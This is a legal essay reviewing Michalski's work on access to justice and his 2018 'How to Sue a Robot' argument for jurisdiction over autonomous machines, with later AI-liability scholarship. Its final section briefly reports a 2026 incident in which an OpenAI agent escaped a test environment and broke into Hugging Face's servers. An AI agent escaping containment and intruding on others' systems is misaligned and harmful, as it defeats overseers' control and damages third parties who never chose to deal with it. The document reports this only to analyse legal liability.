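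Michalski sees the gap as a disparity in effective access to justice. He may be right, but a low number of pro se litigants is ambiguous. Women might be giving up on claims that men would pursue alone, finding lawyers more often, or having fewer disputes that belong in federal court. The mapping study has the same problem. Michalski and Hammond take the high numbers in nonwhite neighborhoods as a sign that people there cannot get lawyers, and the low numbers in rural areas as a sign that people there cannot get to court. Both explanations are plausible, and the evidence on distance supports the rural one. But the number of pro se litigants cannot by itself measure access if both high and low numbers can indicate a lack of it.

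### Lawyers in mass litigation

Having a lawyer doesn't guarantee control over a case either. In an MDL, thousands of people may each have hired a lawyer, but the judge appoints a few lawyers to lead the litigation for everyone, and those positions bring influence and large fees. Michalski wrote about the opioid MDL in 2019. In *Ethics by Appointment* (2023), he discussed what he calls "obscured sanctioning" in these cases.

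A sanction is ordinarily a fine or other penalty that a judge imposes in a public order. As the title hints, an MDL judge can also punish misconduct less visibly, by passing over a lawyer for the next leadership post. This may work well as discipline because the posts are so valuable, but it is difficult to study because appointment orders list the lawyers who were chosen and seldom explain why others were not. A lawyer might miss out because of past misconduct, inexperience, or a judge's wish to appoint new people. Clients have even less information, and they did not choose the lead lawyers.

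## How to Sue a Robot: the 2018 argument about machine defendants

"How to Sue a Robot" concerns injuries whose immediate cause is a machine that no judge can order to do anything. The litigants in Michalski's court data were all people, companies or public bodies, and a judge could order any of them to pay. Michalski defines a robot as a physical machine whose capacity for autonomous decisions is near, at or beyond the human level. He admits the definition is crude. He wants it to cover a truck on the highway when the driver in the next lane cannot tell whether a person or a machine is steering.

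Factory robots had caused few such problems, because employers fenced them off, workers' compensation covered most of the people they hurt, and the machines never crossed a state line. Michalski expected driverless trucks to change all that. Engineers had also begun training machines on data instead of programming every step, which makes it harder to trace a machine's behavior to anything its owner intended.

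### The driverless truck

In Michalski's main example, a foreign company called McIntyre Inc. ships autonomous trucks to the United States, where they pick up and deliver cargo on their own. The company seeks profit wherever it can and excludes no state. One of its trucks crashes in New Jersey and severs four fingers of a man named Nicastro.

Michalski thinks jurisdiction would be fairly simple if a woman had been driving, because driving in New Jersey would have been the deliberate contact with the state that the minimum-contacts test requires. But a truck is property and cannot intend anything. Since the truck acted on its own, nobody at McIntyre had to choose New Jersey either. Michalski concludes that New Jersey's courts have no power over the company, and perhaps no other American court does.

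Michalski adds a version in which New Jersey is the plaintiff. In this version, the state requires companies that make deliveries there to pay into a fund for unemployed workers or for highways. If its courts have no jurisdiction over McIntyre, the company can ignore the law, and it has one more reason to use machines instead of hiring drivers in New Jersey.

The real case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), differed in an important way because the manufacturer sold to American buyers only through an independent distributor. At most four of its machines reached New Jersey, and perhaps only one. Four justices said that a manufacturer must target a state, and that predicting its goods will end up there is not enough. Two more agreed with the result on the narrower ground that a single sale was not enough without a regular flow of sales or some special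 effort to sell in New Jersey.

McIntyre Inc. has no distributor between it and New Jersey. It apparently runs the trucks itself, and a company that sends trucks to look for business in every state has arguably chosen New Jersey too. The test is what the company intended, so it shouldn't matter that the truck has no intentions. Michalski infers that McIntyre had no intent because the truck cannot have any, but that doesn't follow.

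He also relies on *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that the presence of property in a state does not by itself give that state's courts power over its owner. But the Court also said that property could count as a contact, and one of its examples was an injury on an absent owner's land. An injury from an absent owner's truck seems at least as good a reason to make the owner appear in court there.

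The law has since moved further in Nicastro's favor. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021), people injured in Montana and Minnesota sued Ford in those states over cars that, as SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* notes, Ford had made and sold elsewhere. Ford lost 8–0. Crowell & Moring's *The Supreme Court Rejects "Causation-Only" Test for Specific Jurisdiction* (2021) quotes the central rule that when a company "serves a market for a product in a State" and the product injures a resident there, that state's courts may hear the case. If McIntyre regularly delivers in New Jersey, a court could probably extend this reasoning from selling cars to running trucks.

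The example still works if McIntyre does no business in New Jersey. Suppose the truck is carrying cargo from Pennsylvania to New York and picks a route through New Jersey to avoid traffic, with no employee choosing the road. Nicastro might then be unable to sue in New Jersey, his home state, although he would have a decent argument for suing in Pennsylvania, where the trip began. The gap Michalski has found in the law is therefore real, but narrower than his example suggests.

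### Three ways to judge a legal status

Before comparing possible models for robots, Michalski asks how to tell a good model from a bad one. Lawyers can start from what a thing is, which he calls the ontological approach. Judges did this in the 1990s when they asked whether the internet was more like a highway, a shopping mall or a telephone system. Michalski objects that the answer depends on which trait one picks. A robot looks like a possible litigant if its essence is autonomous decision-making, but like a tractor if its essence is mechanical sturdiness.

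The deontological approach starts from moral duties, both to robots and to the people who want to sue them. We may owe robots nothing, but Michalski doesn't want to rule out that some machine might one day deserve moral consideration. He finds this approach just as indeterminate, since people who agree that killing is wrong can still disagree about whether permanently switching off a robot is killing.

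Michalski prefers the functional approach, which looks at the practical effects a legal status would have in and out of court. Judges ask where a corporation is "at home", though no one thinks it has a home as a family does, because the fiction lets them fit companies into rules written for people. He cites his own *Trans-Personal Procedures* on this point, and *The Clash of Procedural Values* for the aims a court has to balance.

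Under his test, a model must meet a minimum on all three approaches and be a good match on at least one. He never says how high the minimum is, which leaves him a lot of room to reject models he dislikes.

### Why he rejects the existing models

The law currently treats robots as property, which fits today's robots because people buy, sell and switch them off. Michalski objects mostly to how this rule works in practice. A robot could be built in Montana and operate only there without being "at home" in Montana, and its owner could live abroad.

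Courts could model their treatment of robots on corporations, which they already know how to handle. But a corporation exists only because someone filed papers with a state, and it has directors and internal rules, whereas a person could build a robot in a garage without telling anyone. This difference seems a weak reason to reject the model, because states already register trucks and a legislature could require owners to register robots too.

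His objection to treating a robot as its owner's subsidiary is better. Courts sometimes treat a parent company and its subsidiary as one if the parent is actually in control, which they can check by reading emails and memos. With a robot, they would have to interpret its software and decide, for example, whether an owner who adjusts a neural network so that the robot seeks work in warm, humid weather has sent it to Florida. Nicastro would need expensive experts to answer that before anyone had discussed the crash, and owners would have a reason to make their code obscure.

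Michalski also objects to using agency law, under which an employer or other principal is liable for what someone does on its behalf. He argues that an agent has to agree to the job, and that the agreement sets the limits of the agent's authority. A robot cannot agree to anything, so its authority would have no limits and all its acts would count as its owner's. He says this would amount to treating the robot as property again. He rejects employees, franchisees and independent contractors as models for similar reasons.

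That contradicts his own complaint about property, which was that the truck's drive through New Jersey did not count as McIntyre's. If everything the truck does counts as McIntyre's act, McIntyre drove through New Jersey, and Nicastro can sue the company there and collect from all its assets. Courts could adopt that rule without deciding whether a truck can consent. The rule would be hard on an owner whose robot did something nobody could have foreseen, but a judge could consider that when deciding whether the owner was liable.

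Michalski finds slavery a disturbingly close model for robot defendants. American slave codes treated human beings as property while holding them responsible for crimes, and sometimes let them sue for their freedom. He rejects the model because the codes were "morally repulsive", and this is the only point in the argument where the moral approach plainly decides the question.

Children have a legal identity apart from their parents, and adults act for them in court, but robots will not grow up and their owners are not their parents. It would also be odd to make a judge approve a truck's settlement to protect the truck. Michalski allows that animals might be a useful model in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, but procedure has no special rules for them. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock proposes using dog law to decide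 who is responsible for an AI agent, software that carries out tasks with little supervision. The two views are compatible, since a rule that makes the owner pay for a bite doesn't determine where the victim can sue.

Michalski doesn't consider ships, which is a surprising omission because they are machines that people can already sue under American law. After a collision at sea, an American court can hear a claim against the vessel itself, seize it in port and have it sold to pay the victim, even if the owner is on another continent.

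### Ease of suing and the amount recovered

A victim who seizes a ship may get no more than the ship is worth. Michalski sees a similar "Faustian bargain" in all the models for robots, since victims can collect less when it is easier to sue.

As an invented example, suppose Nicastro's injuries are worth $600,000, the truck is worth $150,000, and a lawsuit costs him $200,000 abroad or $50,000 in New Jersey. If the truck is property and he has to sue abroad, he can collect in full and keep $400,000 after legal costs. If the truck is like a subsidiary, he can sue in New Jersey, but he can collect only the truck's value, which leaves him $100,000.

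On these numbers, Nicastro should sue abroad if he can raise $200,000 and wait. For someone with a $60,000 injury, a foreign lawsuit would cost more than they could recover, while a local one would leave them $10,000. So a nearby court matters most for small claims, and access to the owner's assets matters most for large ones. Michalski wants to give injured people both, which would leave Nicastro with $550,000.

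He also expects that if victims could collect only from the robot, companies would build cheaper robots that control little or no money. A company can already do something similar by putting each truck into its own small corporation, and then the victims in effect subsidize the business.

Owners might object that special rules are unfair to them and would discourage useful inventions. Michalski answers that procedure already has many exceptions, that robot owners will usually be richer than the people their machines injure, and that society should want "responsible robot technology", not just any robots. He also warns that if victims get nothing, an angry public may demand much harsher laws. His claim about wealth is a guess, and it doesn't fit a dairy farmer with one milking robot. But a company probably shouldn't deploy a truck that it would keep off the road if it had to pay for the truck's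 crashes.

### Separate rules for robots

Michalski proposes working through procedure doctrine by doctrine rather than looking for a single model. For personal jurisdiction, he suggests adding *in robotam* jurisdiction to the usual *in personam* jurisdiction, which is power over a person. Courts would also need rules on where a robot has its domicile for choice of law, how to deliver court papers to it, what to do if it destroys evidence, and whether a plaintiff who loses to the robot can still sue its owner.

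Even a robot's citizenship, which matters for diversity jurisdiction, would take some work to determine. Much like a corporation, a robot could be a citizen of both the place where it was created and the place where it does most of its work. But Michalski isn't sure whether creation means assembling the parts, installing the software or switching the machine on. He also wonders what citizenship a truck from Minnesota would have after years in Canada.

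Nicastro could collect by seizing the truck or by taking a share of its future delivery income. The second idea is ingenious but works poorly for a serious injury. If, hypothetically, the truck clears $8,000 a month and a court gives him a quarter, he needs 25 years to collect $600,000. McIntyre can retire the truck long before then, so he needs access to the company's money. Michalski says that courts must work out how robot and owner share liability, but he doesn't say how, and without an answer the plan doesn't escape the trade-off.

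New Jersey also cannot pass a statute replacing the minimum-contacts test with one friendlier to victims, because the test comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Michalski cites a proposal by the legal scholars William Dodge and Scott Dodson to count a foreign defendant's ties to the whole United States instead of to one state. That would settle the McIntyre example without any law specific to robots. Since *Mallory* (2023), a state might also try requiring companies to agree to be sued there before they run driverless trucks on its roads.

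Michalski concedes that his approach is "super cumbersome" and will probably cause confusion. He defends it by saying that courts and legislators did the same for corporations over many decades. That precedent is not very encouraging, because he also blames the awkward extension of personal jurisdiction to corporations for much of the disarray in that field. Lawyers would have to argue about how autonomous a machine must be before the new rules apply, and someone with a $9,000 claim cannot pay for that argument. Michalski offers no precise line between a drone that can fly itself home when it loses its signal and a truck that works for years without human input.

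Michalski argues that procedure need not follow substantive law, so courts need not wait for legislators to let robots own property before allowing suits against them. Others might object that until then there is nothing to collect from a robot, but he replies that a court can already take the machine or its earnings. He adds that a truck could hold bitcoin and pay for its own fuel without anyone's permission. The bitcoin example adds little to his case, because a court would presumably treat the truck's bitcoin as its owner's property.

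His own worry is that robots might "slowly, unintentionally, clandestinely" follow the path of corporations, which gained a separate status in court long before they gained constitutional rights. He covered much of this corporate history in his 2013 article on political rights, which he doesn't cite here. He calls the danger highly speculative and treats it as a reason to start the discussion early, but he proposes no safeguard. It is also a reason to prefer a rule that attributes a robot's acts to its owner, because the robot would then have no separate status from which rights could develop.

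### Other work on robot liability

Michalski leaves court orders aside in a footnote, but Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, find that such orders fit robots badly. Judges enforce their orders against people and companies by threatening to punish them for contempt. Telling a robot to stop doing something can be hard, and telling it to take some action may be harder. If Lemley and Casey are right, winning a case against a robot would be less useful than Michalski's article implies, at least for a plaintiff who wants the robot's behavior to change.

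Michalski also assumes that tort law will need adjusting, because negligence is a poor fit for machines. In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2020) disputes the growing consensus that robots will seriously challenge negligence law. Even if Casey is right, Michalski's question remains, because Nicastro needs a court to hear his case before he can prove anything. Cofone (2018) takes a view closer to Michalski's in *Servers and Waiters*, arguing that robots and AI agents lie on a continuum between tools and people.

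Scholarship from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns tort law and seems to include no direct reply to *in robotam* jurisdiction. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that tort law needs refinement rather than an overhaul. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* proposes rules that are clearer and more favorable to plaintiffs on when a defendant owes a duty to guard against injuries by AI agents. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes the popular idea of making someone pay for every AI harm regardless of fault. The law firm Jones Walker describes a proposal by Gervais and Nay to treat AI systems as agents without legal personhood and attribute their conduct to the people or institutions behind them. Applied to jurisdiction, that proposal is close to the agency rule that Michalski dismissed.

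### Software without a body

All of this later work includes software or could easily extend to it, but Michalski deliberately left software out. He argued that people usually choose to use a program and can then accept a contract clause that says where they may sue, whereas a driverless car can hit someone who never chose to deal with it. He cited *Transferred Justice*, his study of what courts do with such clauses, and granted that companies can abuse them. Software is also hard to locate and count. He wasn't sure whether Apple's assistant Siri is one thing or a separate thing in every phone.

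The point about choice was already doubtful in 2018. One of Michalski's footnotes cites Google Duplex, a program that phoned businesses to make bookings, and the people who answered hadn't chosen to deal with it. Today's agents send messages, edit files and use other companies' services for their users, so they regularly affect people who never agreed to it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Like Nicastro, Hugging Face had no choice in the matter.

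California sued OpenAI over the break-in that November. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes the state's attorney general: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." A new California law also stops developers from arguing in civil cases that the AI system itself is responsible (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

Finding a court was easy because OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A case against a foreign developer whose agent broke into an Oklahoma hospital's records would be much closer to Michalski's truck example. The hospital never agreed to deal with the agent, and perhaps nobody at the developer chose Oklahoma. Unlike in Michalski's example, there would also be no truck to seize.
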